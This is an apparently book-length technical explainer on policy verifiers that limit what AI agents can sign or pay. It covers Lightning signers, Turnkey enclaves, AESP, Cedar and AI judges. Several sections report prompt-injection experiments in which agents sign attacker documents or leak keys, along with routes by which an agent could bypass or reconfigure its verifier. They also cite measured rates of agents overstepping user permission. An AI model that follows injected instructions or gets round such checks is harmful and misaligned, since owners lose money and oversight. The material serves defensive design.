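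A verifier cannot parse a request if it receives only a hash, because nobody can read a payee or an amount out of a hash. Most signature methods first reduce the message to a short hash, often 32 bytes, and many signing devices accept that hash directly. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agent payments whose signing component parses the payment, applies the rules to the parsed values instead of those the caller declares, and offers no function for signing a bare hash.

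A verifier can parse every field correctly and still miss what a transaction does. A Bitcoin transaction lists the amounts it pays out, but not the amounts it spends or the fee. It only refers to the earlier transactions that the money came from, so the verifier has to obtain those amounts separately. Any money spent but not paid out goes as a fee to the miner who adds the transaction to the blockchain. If a transaction spends 1,000,000 units, pays a supplier 600,000 and returns 100,000 to the owner, the miner gets 300,000. A verifier that checks only destinations approves this transaction because both destinations are legitimate. Similarly, an Ethereum transaction can transfer nothing itself but give a stranger permission to withdraw tokens later. Wang's design includes such allowances among the values to check.

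The bytes that the verifier checks must also be the bytes that the key signs. Otherwise there are at least three ways to slip a different payment through:

- The verifier checks a file, and the signer opens the same file a moment later. The agent changes it in between. Making a private copy at the start prevents this.
- The verifier parses the message and writes it out again before signing. In JSON, a common text format, the same data can have many spellings, as Turnkey notes, because the order of fields and the spaces may vary. The rewritten message may differ from the one the verifier checked, perhaps because the program dropped a field that it didn't recognise.
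- The verifier and the relying party read the same bytes differently. If a JSON message contains the field "amount" twice, some programs use the first value and others the last. A verifier could approve $13 while the bank pays $13,000.

The verifier parses requests strictly, accepting only one encoding of each message and rejecting duplicate fields, unknown fields and extra bytes at the end. Alternatively, it can build the payment message itself from the values it has approved, so the key never signs bytes the agent wrote.

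When the verifier cannot parse a message, it should refuse to sign. But if a bank adds a harmless new field to its format, this rule will stop payments until someone updates the verifier. Wang's design sends unreadable requests to a person, which is safe only if that person has another way to find out what the bytes do. A reviewer who sees only a string of hexadecimal digits can't tell what the request would do. Penumbra, a blockchain project, keeps its basic signing rules narrow by excluding votes by validators, the operators who maintain the chain. An owner who wants to allow those votes has to write a separate policy.

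### The Validating Lightning Signer

The Validating Lightning Signer (VLS) is open-source software that applies these ideas to Lightning, a network for fast Bitcoin payments. Two parties lock money in a shared blockchain account called a channel. They then pay each other by exchanging signed transactions, called commitments, that they normally don't publish. Each commitment divides the channel's money between them, and either party can publish its latest one to close the channel and collect its share.

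Each new commitment replaces the one before. To enforce this, each party gives the other a secret that cancels its own old commitment. If a party publishes a cancelled commitment anyway, the other can use the secret to take everything in the channel.

A Lightning node, the program that manages channels, has to sign at any hour with no person watching, much like a purchasing agent. Nodes usually hold their own keys, but VLS moves the keys to a separate signer, and its developers assume that an attacker fully controls the node. Devrandom (2022), in *Blind Signing Considered Harmful*, argues that a separate signer without checks is worse than none, because an attacker who controls the node can still get anything signed, and the signer is a second place to attack. If the yearly chance of a break-in were 5% at the node and 2% at the signer, independently, adding the signer would raise the chance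 of losing the money from 5% to 6.9%.

That argument leaves out one benefit. The attacker can't copy the key, so they lose access when the owner shuts down the node. This may not help much in Lightning, since a single signature can close a channel and send its money to the attacker.

Devrandom, writing for the project, said the signer must enforce more than 50 rules, many of which depend on earlier events. Validating Lightning Signer's source file *channel.rs* contains an example. Suppose Alice's channel holds $1,000. Commitment 7 gives her $600, and after she pays $50, commitment 8 will give her $550. Her node asks the signer for the secret that cancels commitment 7.

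The signer stores the number of the next commitment it expects. For example, this number is 8 until the signer has validated commitment 8 with the other party's signature on it, and then it becomes 9. The signer refuses to release the secret for commitment *n* if *n* + 2 is greater than the stored number.

- Before commitment 8 is in place: 7 + 2 = 9, which is greater than 8, so the signer refuses.
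- Afterwards: 9 is not greater than 9, so the signer releases the secret.

If Alice cancelled commitment 7 too early, she would have no commitment she could safely publish and would depend on the other party's goodwill to get her money back. The node sends the same request in both cases, so the signer can determine the right answer only from its memory. A verifier that checked each request in isolation could not enforce this rule.

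Other rules compare two payments. When a node forwards a payment from one channel to another, the verifier checks that at least as much money comes in as goes out. Without this check, an attacker who controlled the node could take in $5 and forward $500 to an accomplice.

### What the audit found

*A security review of Validating Lightning Signer architecture and code* (Riard, 2023) reports six critical weaknesses, each a missing check, found in an audit done with the VLS team.

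| What the signer did not check | What an attacker could do |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a new channel uses an older, unsafe format | Capture almost all of the channel's value through fees |
| The total of small payments that a channel gives up as miners' fees | Capture a minority of the channel's value, given a little mining power |
| The gap between the deadlines on the two halves of a forwarded payment | Take forwarded money twice, up to the channel's limit on payments in progress |
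| The time lock on a transaction that reclaims an expired payment | Freeze the payment or take it twice |
| Whether the transaction funding a channel uses an older kind of input | Freeze the channel's full value |
| The size and fee rate of transactions | Drain money into fees, given enough mining power to produce one block |

Three of the six concern fees, which a Bitcoin signer has to calculate for itself. In these attacks, money could be lost to fees even if every signed transaction paid only permitted destinations. Riard also found that the developers had not yet written some other critical rules. The project already knew of the issues and committed to addressing them.

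Later code addresses at least some of the six findings. Validating Lightning Signer's *Branches* shows work from April 2023 on enforcing a maximum size for commitments. In version 0.14.0, the project's *mod.rs* limits on-chain transactions to 32 kilobytes and, by default, caps on-chain fees at 0.01 bitcoin a day. The same version labels the unsafe channel format "deprecated", but the label alone doesn't make the signer refuse it. These changes don't address the deadlines, the time lock or the funding inputs, so they don't show that the project has closed all six.

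A verifier can refuse a bad request, but it can't make the node send a necessary one. If the other party publishes a cancelled commitment, Alice has a limited time to claim the money, and her node has to start the process. According to the documentation for Validating Lightning Signer's *vls-core 0.14.0*, the signer's tracking of the blockchain is incomplete, so a malicious node can steal by doing nothing after such a breach. To prevent this, the verifier would need to watch the blockchain itself and either raise the alarm or act.

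According to the same documentation, there is no way to recover if the signer loses its stored state. This warning may be out of date, because a draft announcement of Validating Lightning Signer's 2023 beta lists encrypted cloud backup and recovery from signer failure among its features. Still, any verifier that relies on stored state is at risk if it loses that state. With an empty payment history, the purchasing verifier calculates that the agent has spent nothing today, so a verifier should stop signing if its history is missing.

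VLS also lets the operator turn chosen refusals into warnings, so that the signer logs the violation but signs anyway. This helps a developer track down a false alarm, but if the operator forgets to undo the setting, the signer will keep signing requests that break that rule.

According to *Validating Lightning Signer*, a page from OpenSats, a charity that funds the project, the team released version 0.14 in late 2025 and was still working towards a 1.0 release fit for real money. Greenlight, Blockstream's hosted Lightning service, already uses the design. Blockstream runs the node in its cloud, while the signer runs on the customer's device.

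### Turnkey's separate enclaves

VLS keeps its rules and keys in one program. Turnkey splits the work between several enclaves and treats everything outside them as hostile, including its own database and staff. This account comes from the company's description of its product. A payment on Ethereum goes through these steps:

1. The agent signs its request and sends it to a coordinator, an ordinary program that carries messages between the enclaves.
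2. The parser enclave reads the unsigned transaction, extracts fields such as the destination and the amount, and signs the result.
3. The policy enclave verifies the agent's signature and the parser's, applies the customer's rules, and signs a ruling. The ruling contains the decision, the time and the full request, including the data to be signed.
4. The signer enclave verifies the ruling, decrypts the customer's key and signs the data inside the ruling.

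The signer takes the data it signs from the ruling, so the coordinator can't substitute another payment after the check. It can lose or delay messages, but it can't alter one without invalidating a signature.

The rules also need protection, because a database administrator could otherwise add a user or restore an old version in which a dismissed employee still had access. A fourth enclave, the notarizer, signs each version of the customer's data together with the time, and renews the signature regularly. The other enclaves reject data whose signature is too old. Until an old version's signature expires, restoring that version could give access back to someone the customer has removed.

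The policy enclave keeps no record of earlier payments. It receives everything it needs with each request except the time, which it gets from a trusted clock. This makes the enclave simpler and easier to restart. But a daily cap then depends on someone supplying the correct running total, and even a slightly outdated total can let payments exceed the cap. A rule such as "no payment above $2,000" doesn't need a running total.

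Turnkey refuses any request that no rule allows, and a rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it. The service skips these rules when enough root users, the administrators who set up an account, approve a request. A new account starts with one root user, whose approval is enough. If a developer gives the agent that first user's credentials, none of the rules will restrict the agent.

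In early 2025, Turnkey's customers had to take the company's word for which code was running in its enclaves. Turnkey says customers can verify the enclaves by attestation, but at that time it used the start-up proofs only internally and had not yet made them available to customers.

### AESP's eight checks

AESP, short for Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, puts the rules in a fixed order. An owner can give an agent several policies, and for each one the software checks:

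1. the amount of the payment
2. the time of day
3. the destination address
4. the blockchain
5. the method, meaning the kind of operation
6. whether this is the agent's first payment under the policy, if the owner wants to review those
7. the balance that would remain
8. the daily, weekly and monthly budgets

In AESP, a payment goes ahead if it passes all eight checks under any one policy, and otherwise goes to the owner for review. Suppose one policy allows $100 to a particular supplier and another, written for emergencies, allows $5,000 to anyone. The agent can pay the supplier $5,000. An owner using Turnkey could add a rule that denies such payments. Adding a policy in AESP can only widen what the agent may do, so the owner would have to find and narrow the emergency policy.

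If the list of permitted addresses is empty, AESP skips the address check and permits every address. Wang partly makes up for this by requiring the owner's fingerprint or face scan before anyone can clear the list, but that does not help an owner who never filled it in.

AESP's headline figures are targets, with results left to a later report. Wang hypothesises that the software will block at least 90% of unauthorised payments, block or send for review at most 5% of legitimate ones, and add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment. The paper does report 208 software tests, which check that the parts of the code behave as intended.

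The planned experiment uses 1,500 artificial requests: 1,000 attacks and 500 legitimate requests. About 950 of the attacks break at least one of the eight rules, for example by exceeding the limit or using a forbidden address. The other 50 or so pass every rule individually but form a suspicious pattern, such as using up the day's budget within minutes. Because of this mix, working code should catch about 95% of the attacks. That result would confirm that the checks run correctly, but it would provide little evidence about how many real attacks break a rule.

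Wang's definition of "blocked" also conflicts with the published procedure. A payment counts as blocked only if the software rejects it without involving a person, but the procedure's only outcomes are approval and review. As written, the full system would send nearly all of the 950 rule-breaking requests to the owner and block almost none. The 90% target makes sense only for the simplified version in the experiment, which discards any request that fails.

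### Small verifiers and what a proof can show

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely. The purchasing verifier's rules fit on half a page, so a colleague can read them all in one sitting and ask what happens in each case. VLS can't be that small, because it has to repeat part of the node's logic to judge a Lightning request.

Even the purchasing verifier has too many possible inputs to test them all. Amounts up to $500,000 in cents, daily totals up to $10,000 in cents and 41 kinds of payee (the 40 suppliers and everyone else) make about 2 × 10^15 combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 65 years. Formal verification instead uses a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input.

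The property here could be that automatic payments never total more than $10,000 in any 24 hours. The proof is that the total starts at zero, the verifier adds a payment only if the new total is at most $10,000, and payments that drop out of the 24-hour window only lower the total.

But the argument relies on every amount being positive. If the parser accepts a payment of −$5,000, the recorded total falls by $5,000 and the agent can spend that much more. A person reading the code might overlook this, but a proof checker will reject the proof until someone adds the condition that amounts must be positive.

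Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules from Amazon Web Services, makes this kind of analysis practical. The rule for automatic payments might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"purchasing",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource == Account::"main"
) when {
    context.knownSupplier &&
    context.cents > 0 &&
    context.cents <= 200000 &&
    context.total24h + context.cents <= 1000000
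};
```

A Cedar policy can also contain "forbid" rules. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The language has no loops, so every evaluation finishes, and a program can translate the rules into logical formulas.

That allows two kinds of proof, the first of which is about Cedar itself. Its developers modeled the language in Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs, and proved general properties, such as that a matching "forbid" rule always wins. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare it with the model by giving both a large number of random policies and requests, so the link between the proof and the running program still depends on testing.

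The other kind concerns an owner's rules. When someone edits a policy, a solver can determine whether the new version permits any request the old one refused and, if so, give an example. The comparison covers every request the rules can describe, including ones nobody thought to test.

Neither kind covers the values that go into the rules. Cedar doesn't parse payments or remember past ones, so another program has to work out the amount, the 24-hour total and whether the supplier is known. If that program reads $13,000 as $13, the proof remains valid but the $13,000 is still paid. If Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for instance because a field is missing, it skips that rule. This is safe for a "permit" rule, but skipping a "forbid" rule may let through a payment that should have been blocked. Cedar can catch most such mistakes in advance by checking policies against a description of the expected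 fields.

A proof that a policy engine enforces its rules correctly also doesn't show that the rules are right. Turnkey's guide to its policy language says the condition "approvers.count() > 2" takes effect when any two users approve, but it actually requires three. Even a perfectly verified engine would enforce three, because no proof about the engine can show that the author meant two. This mistake makes the rule stricter than intended, but it is just as easy to make one that's too loose. Even a rule written exactly as intended can allow a bad payment. The rule for automatic payments above is what the purchasing company wanted, yet it still allows payment of the forged $1,900 invoice.

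### When the agent and the verifier fail together

A separate verifier helps most when problems with the agent don't affect the verifier. The invented figures from before were a 5% yearly chance that an attacker controls the agent's side and a 2% chance that one defeats the verifier. If these events are independent, both happen in 0.1% of years. If both programs instead run on one server, with an additional 1% chance that someone takes over the whole server, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times as high, and improving the rules would not lower it much because most of it comes from the server takeover.

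Running the policy verifier on the same machine as the agent is cheap and fast, but the agent or an attacker may be able to bypass it. In the browser version of AESP, the policy engine and the key run in a background process separate from the agent but inside the same browser. Wang states that the protection disappears if the agent can call the signing functions directly, and that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software running the process exposes the keys. For servers, he suggests keeping the rules and totals in a file owned by a different user account. This stops an agent with ordinary permissions, but not one that can become administrator.

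Putting the verifier on a separate machine does not help if one login controls both machines. An agent that manages a company's cloud servers may hold credentials that let it restart the verifier, replace its software, or restore yesterday's copy of its database, which also brings back yesterday's total. A coding agent might have permission to change the verifier's source code, which the company's release system then installs automatically. In each case, the request still goes through a verifier, but the agent can control what that verifier does.

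If the node and the signer share code, one bug can make both wrong in the same way, even if nobody has broken into either. Validating Lightning Signer (VLS) builds its commitments with functions from LDK, a library that many Lightning nodes also use. When the node runs on LDK too, a bug in those functions could lead the node to propose a bad commitment and the signer to accept it. Core Lightning, the other node software that VLS supports, has its own code, so the same bug would probably cause a mismatch and a refusal. With separate code, however, somebody has to write and maintain the same logic twice, and the two versions will sometimes produce different results for a valid payment.

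An owner can test for much of this by using only the agent's credentials, on the agent's machine, to try to sign without the verifier, change a rule, reset the total, restart the verifier, and publish a new version of its code. All five attempts should fail.

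## Rules, prior commitments and AI judges: what a verifier can decide

A verifier that nobody can bypass still approves the forged $1,900 invoice from the purchasing example. To refuse it, the verifier would need to know what the company had ordered. Verifiers can use three kinds of check:

- **A fixed rule** applies to every request in the same way, like the limit of $2,000 on automatic payments.
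- **A comparison with a prior commitment** uses something the owner recorded before the agent started work. If the company's staff record each order in a system that the agent can't write to, the verifier finds no order that matches the forged invoice and refuses to pay it.
- **A judge** is a second language model that reads the owner's instruction and the signing request and decides whether they fit together.

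Rules and commitments run as ordinary code, so they give the same answer to the same request every time. An AI judge can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it sometimes gets them wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

### Committing to a document by its hash

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at a Huawei security laboratory in Helsinki, built a signing service that uses all three kinds of check and tested it with prompt-injected agents. The most dependable part is a commitment by hash. The service uses SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The check works like this:

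1. The owner reviews a document and approves its exact contents.
2. Before the agent reads any email, web page or other outside material, the owner computes the document's hash and registers it with the verifier. The agent has no access to the command that does this.
3. The agent starts work and at some point asks for a signature on a document.
4. The verifier computes the hash of the document it has received.
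5. If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses. The comparison takes less than a millisecond.

The verifier doesn't have to understand the document, because the owner has already read it.

The prototype holds one commitment at a time, and each new one replaces the last. If an owner could register ten contracts at once, a prompt injection might get the agent to sign the wrong one, and the verifier would approve it because its hash was on the list.

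The commitment also has to cover the contents of what the owner approved. Check Point Research found that the code editor Cursor tied a user's approval of a tool configuration only to its name, so an attacker could change the command inside it after approval. A hash of the configuration would have exposed the change. But if the owner carelessly approves a patch with a back door in it, the hash will still match and the verifier will let the agent sign the patch.

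### A reviewed patch and a bug fix that does not exist yet

Sambrook and Sovio give two cases where this works. In one, a developer has reviewed an exact patch and asks a coding agent only to apply and commit it. The developer can register the patch's hash in advance, so no person has to approve the signature, and nothing the agent reads later can change what it can sign.

A Git commit includes the time and the identifier of the previous commit, which the developer doesn't know in advance, so the prototype signs a fingerprint of the resulting files together with the commit message. Git's own tools can't verify such a signature, and the researchers leave verification to whoever deploys the system.

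In the other case, the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug. The fix doesn't exist until the agent has read the code, where an attacker may have planted instructions, so there is no hash to register beforehand. The judge checks the signing request first and can reject it. If it doesn't, the prototype asks a person to approve the signature and treats silence as a refusal.

### Committing to conditions

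An owner who can't name the exact document may still know some of its properties. For example, the bug fix should change files in only one folder, or the payment should go to a particular supplier and be no more than $1,500. The owner can set such conditions before the document exists, and ordinary code can check whether the document meets them.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the user set such conditions as limits in a signed "open mandate", which each party that checks the eventual purchase must enforce. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested the protocol and found that it matches permitted payees by merchant identifier, so a dishonest seller cannot pass as a permitted payee by displaying a familiar name. But *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that enforcing the limits does not show that they capture what the user wanted.

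AP2 users can also sign a goal in free text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) gives the example of an order for a particular running shoe in men's size 10. Code can verify the signature on that order, but it can't tell from the text alone whether a shopping cart satisfies it. The shopping agent makes that judgment, and it chooses between product entries whose text merchants write.

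An owner might have a model turn the free text into conditions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026). One agent read a request and wrote down each requirement as an exact quotation and a condition that code could check. Separate code signed the list and, after other agents had done the work, checked their final decision against it. The tasks, such as configuring access rights or payments, were synthetic, and the researchers knew the correct requirements for each.

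The signature reliably exposed changes to the list after signing. But when the researchers planted a single malicious line before that point, the share of runs that ended in a decision breaking one of the user's requirements rose sharply:

| Model | Without an attack | With one injected line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

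In every bad decision made under attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, no bad decision got through, even under the other attacks they tried. These are small models, and larger ones might resist better, but the results support registering commitments before any model reads outside material and having the owner write or review the conditions.

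### What happened when attackers asked for signatures

Sambrook and Sovio took their attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined three ordinary tasks, such as reading a contract and signing it, with four attacker goals. Two goals were to get a different document signed, one was to get an extra document signed before the real task, and one was to read out the private key. They ran each of the twelve combinations four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), with and without protection, for 144 trials per condition. In both conditions, they told the models to follow all instructions they encountered, so that the models' own caution would not hide the effect of the checks.

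The unprotected trials used two set-ups. For the three signing goals, the key stayed behind the same hardware interface as in the protected trials, and only the checks were off. For the goal of stealing the key, the agent had access to an ordinary folder with the key in a file. The overall figure of 18.1% combines the two.

| Attacker's goal | Trials in each condition | Successes without checks | Successes with all checks | What stopped the attack |
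| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign a different document | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | Hash comparison |
| Sign an extra document first | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | Hash comparison |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | There was no key file to read |
| All | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

The agent could not read the key in any of the 18 successes in the upper two rows, so hardware storage by itself failed in 18 of 108 trials, or one in six.

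An attack on a committed document could succeed only if the attacker's document had the same hash as the approved one, so the zero successes mainly confirm that the code works as designed. The statistical upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate treats the trials as independent, but each combination ran four times at settings that make a model's answers nearly repeat, so the effective number of trials is smaller.

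An owner can't infer much about another agent from the unprotected rates. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but never gave away the key, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong document in 1 of 24 trials and gave away the key in 6 of 12. An earlier run of gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting company had a rate of 21.7% instead of 14.6%. Only one of 48 attacks succeeded against a fourth model, Minimax-M27. The researchers left it out of the totals because a model that refuses nearly everything can't be used to test whether the checks work. Including it would have lowered the unprotected rate to 27 in 192, or about 14%.

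The checks also have to allow legitimate work. The researchers gave each model four harmless signing tasks, with and without protection. The models finished all 20 tasks they attempted, ten in each condition. gpt-oss-120b did not attempt two of the tasks in either condition. One protected task needed a person's approval, which the test program gave automatically, so the result doesn't show whether a real person would have approved it or how quickly.

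In a second series of trials, the attack came through the agent's tool descriptions. Agents often get tools from outside servers, and a dishonest server can put instructions in those descriptions. The researchers wrote three such descriptions to get the agent to sign the attacker's file. With the checks off, the descriptions worked in 17 of 27 trials. When the file's hash had to match one committed beforehand, they never worked, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker reached the agent.

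When the user made an open-ended request and nobody had registered a hash, two models signed the attacker's file in 87% and 100% of their 30 trials. Requiring a person's approval brought this to zero, but no person took part, and the system refused the requests when they timed out. A tired reviewer might have approved some of them.

The researchers tested their own design against four attacker goals, a small sample of what an attacker might try. The injection tests ran on SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM but has no physical protection, although the service's ordinary tests also passed on a real TPM. The researchers assumed that the operating system was sound, and their prototype keeps ordinary logs that an intruder could edit.

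### What the judge could tell from a file name

The judge in these tests was a small model, selene-mini. Its input contained the user's original request and a short description of the proposed signature, which listed the tool, the key, the file name, the file's size and the start of its hash. The input also indicated whether the session had taken in outside content. It excluded the document and anything the agent had written about it, so an attacker couldn't pass the judge free text. But the agent chooses the file name, and an injection can influence that choice.

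To see how much the judge could do alone, Sambrook and Sovio turned off the hash comparison and the human approval.

| What the user asked the agent to sign | What the attacker substituted | Success without the judge | Success with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 90% | 0% |
| contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 75% | 73% |
| No particular document | appendix_b.txt | 63% | 67% |

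The upper two rows combine 60 trials on two models, and the last covers 30 trials on one. The judge stopped every attempt when the substitute had an unrelated name, but blocked none of the 60 when it had a name that a real second draft might have. The attacks that failed in those 60 trials did so because the agent hadn't followed the injection. When the user named no document, the judge had nothing to compare the file name with. It had also done well against a file called budget_leak.txt, but its instructions told it to block names containing words like "leak", which a sensible attacker would avoid.

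The researchers conclude that the system should never depend on the judge. Their design doesn't, because without the judge every bad request would still fail the hash comparison or go to a person. They keep it because each correct refusal spares someone an interruption, and people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. But in the open-ended tests, where every request went to a person, the judge approved all 264 signing calls it reviewed, so it spared no one an interruption.

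### Would a better judge help?

A stronger model given more than file names would probably have done better than selene-mini. But an attacker can write the documents that a judge would need to read, and can use them to manipulate the judge in the same way as the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025), David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends using safeguards that don't involve a language model to limit what a system can do.

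*Agent-Sentry* (2026) accepts some of that risk. It applies rules first and calls a judge only when the rules don't settle the decision. Suppose a user says "pay the bill from bills.txt" and the file contains an account number new to the system. A rule against unfamiliar accounts would block a payment the user asked for. The judge instead receives an excerpt of the file, marked as data, and assesses whether the number comes from the normal contents of a bill or from a passage giving instructions. This could catch a crude injection, but it would help less against a well-made forgery in which the attacker's account number replaces a supplier's.

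Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses an AI judge on a large scale to decide which commands may run without a person's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. When Anthropic included both, the judge did worse on real cases where an agent had overstepped. The deployed version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history.

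Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the judge blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands and paid human testers caught 13.6%. This is the company's evidence about its own product, and it concerns commands, not signatures. But it suggests that a good judge can catch more dangerous commands than a person who has been clicking "approve" all day. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

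An 11% miss rate matters more when an attacker can retry, a tactic that gains nothing against a hash comparison. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. Claude Code calls in a person after three blocks in a row, but on the same assumption the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is still about 30%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

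Chen and colleagues compared a fixed check with a model acting as judge on the same decisions. In 61 cases where agents running on Qwen3-8B had broken one of the user's requirements, the fixed check caught 78.7% and the judge caught 59.0%. The judge also raised more false alarms. The same small model served as agent and judge, so the gap may not hold for better judges, but the kinds of failure probably will. The fixed check missed a violation when its list of conditions was wrong, which an owner can correct by reading the list, whereas a judge can reach the wrong answer even when given the right list.

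### The cost in time

A request took about 10 milliseconds to pass the fixed checks and be signed on SoftHSM, and about 350 milliseconds on the TPM, nearly all of it spent on the chip itself. The judge added roughly a second in either case.

The difference grew when many agents signed at once. With 20 agents and no judge, Sambrook and Sovio measured about 20 signatures a second on SoftHSM. With the judge, the rate stayed near 0.8 a second however many agents there were, because one copy of the model on one graphics card handled the requests one at a time. At 20 agents, the average wait was almost 24 seconds. A second copy of the model would raise the limit but cost more. A rate of 0.8 signatures a second is ample for a company that pays a few dozen invoices a day.

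Even without the judge, the TPM limited how many requests the system could handle. With 20 agents, 67 of 100 requests failed. The chip worked so slowly that many of the agents' 300-second sessions expired before it reached their requests.

### A second route to the key

If an agent can also use its key through a developer's Git program, as in the earlier example, it can bypass the rules, the hash comparison and the judge. Sambrook and Sovio suggest giving the agent and people separate keys and storing these in separate compartments of the device, each with its own PIN.

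If the agent could call the command that registers a hash, it could also get around a single check by committing to the attacker's document and then having it signed. The prototype therefore keeps that command, and the one that approves waiting requests, off the agent's list of tools. It also marks a session as soon as the agent fetches a web page, and every later signature in that session needs a person's approval. Files don't carry this mark, so an agent that saved a malicious page to disk and read it back in a new session would appear to be working only with local material. The prototype prevents this by giving the agent no tool for writing files, but an agent that fixes bugs needs one. The researchers say that for such agents, the mark would have to follow the file.

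Closing every route to one key is not enough if the relying party also accepts other keys. Many code hosts let a developer register several signing keys. An agent logged in to the developer's account could create its own key, register it there and sign anything with it, without using the hardware device or the verifier.

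## Allow-lists of destinations, operations and paths

When an agent can use a key that relying parties accept only through the verifier, what it can do depends on the verifier's fixed rules, most of which are lists. The verifier signs only what the owner has put on an allow-list, or everything except what the owner has put on a deny-list.

### Why list what is permitted

A deny-list can block only known dangers. Turnkey warns customers that a list of bad contracts doesn't work, because an attacker can put a new contract on the blockchain. An allow-list of a company's suppliers is easier to keep current, because suppliers change slowly while an attacker can create new addresses for almost nothing.

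Mistakes also do less damage on an allow-list. One type of Turnkey rule compares contract addresses case-sensitively, so an entry typed in lower case never matches. On an allow-list, this blocks a legitimate contract and someone soon complains, but on a deny-list it lets a dangerous contract through unnoticed. Missing information has a similar effect. A Solana transaction can refer to an account by its position in a table stored on the blockchain. Turnkey doesn't look the account up, so it checks its rules against a placeholder that matches no listed address. An allow-list then refuses the transaction, while a deny-list lets it pass.

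The verifier has to enforce the allow-list, because the agent might ignore a list in its instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models an explicit list of permitted tools in the prompt, and up to 37% of adversarial attempts still succeeded. When a program outside the model did the filtering, unauthorised calls fell to zero.

### What an owner can list

The simplest entries on an allow-list are payees, which the owner lists by bank account number or blockchain address. The owner should list a token by the address of its contract, because anyone can create a token and call it "USDC", the name of a widely used token that tracks the US dollar. For a smart contract (a program on a blockchain), the owner can list the functions the agent may call and the argument values it may use. For code, the owner can list repositories and the file paths the agent may change.

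An owner can also list what each key may sign for. Wallet software often computes many keys from one secret, the seed, through hierarchical key derivation, and a path identifies each key. In the path m/44'/60'/2'/0/7, "m" is the master key, 44' is the numbering scheme, 60' stands for Ethereum, 2' is the owner's third account (counting starts at 0), 0 marks ordinary receiving addresses, and 7 is the eighth key in that series. At each step, the software hashes the number with data from the parent key and adds the result to the parent's private key, so the same seed and path always give the same key. An apostrophe means the hash includes the parent's private key. Without the apostrophe, someone who has a child's private key, the parent's public key and a value stored with that public key can repeat the hash and subtract the result from the child's private key to get the parent's.

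If the company keeps its treasury at m/44'/60'/0' and gives the agent m/44'/60'/2', the verifier can refuse any of the agent's requests that name a key outside that second path. Wallets commonly use the same key on many Ethereum-compatible networks, so the path doesn't determine which network a payment is on. The allow-list also needs the chain ID of each permitted network.

A rule about key derivation can permit more than intended if it omits a check. For Spark, a payment network built on Bitcoin, Turnkey's rules can test the index of a "static deposit" key. The index reads as 0 when the request uses another kind of key, but 0 is also a valid index. A rule that permits index 0 without checking the kind of key would therefore permit the other kinds too.

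### The purchasing agent's list

Suppose the company also lets its purchasing agent pay three of the 40 suppliers in USDC and sign commits that record its orders.

| Task | Key | Destination | Permitted operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank payment | Bank key | 40 supplier accounts | Payment of up to $2,000 |
| USDC payment | m/44'/60'/2'/0/7 | USDC contract on Ethereum | "transfer" of up to 2,000 USDC to one of three supplier addresses |
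| Order record | Commit key | The "purchasing" repository | Changes to files in orders/2026/ |

USDC payments count towards the $10,000 daily cap. Larger bank payments and those to new payees still wait 24 hours, and the verifier refuses everything else. If enough of the cap remains, it treats five requests as follows.

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay $1,340 to a known supplier's bank account | Sign | Every field matches |
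| Transfer 900 USDC to a listed supplier address | Sign | Every field matches |
| Make the same transfer with the key at m/44'/60'/0'/0/0 | Refuse | That key belongs to the treasury |
| Call "approve" on the USDC contract | Refuse | Only "transfer" is on the list |
| Commit changes to an order record and to .github/workflows/build.yml | Refuse | The second file is outside the folder |

The file in the last request can contain commands that the code host runs automatically, so an attacker could gain much more from it than from a false order record.

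### One transaction, decoded

The 900 USDC transfer shows why the contract's address alone is too coarse. The main parts of the unsigned transaction are these:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| to | 0xA0b86991…3606eB48 | The USDC contract |
| value | 0 | No ether, Ethereum's own currency |
| data, first 4 bytes | a9059cbb | The function transfer(address, uint256) |
| data, next 32 bytes | 000…5c1e…91d7 | The supplier's address |
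| data, last 32 bytes | 000…35a4e900 | 900,000,000 millionths, or 900 USDC |

The "to" field contains the address of the token's contract, and the supplier's address appears only in the data. A rule that checks only "to" would let the agent send its whole USDC balance to anyone. It would also let the agent call "approve" by changing the first four bytes of the data to 095ea7b3.

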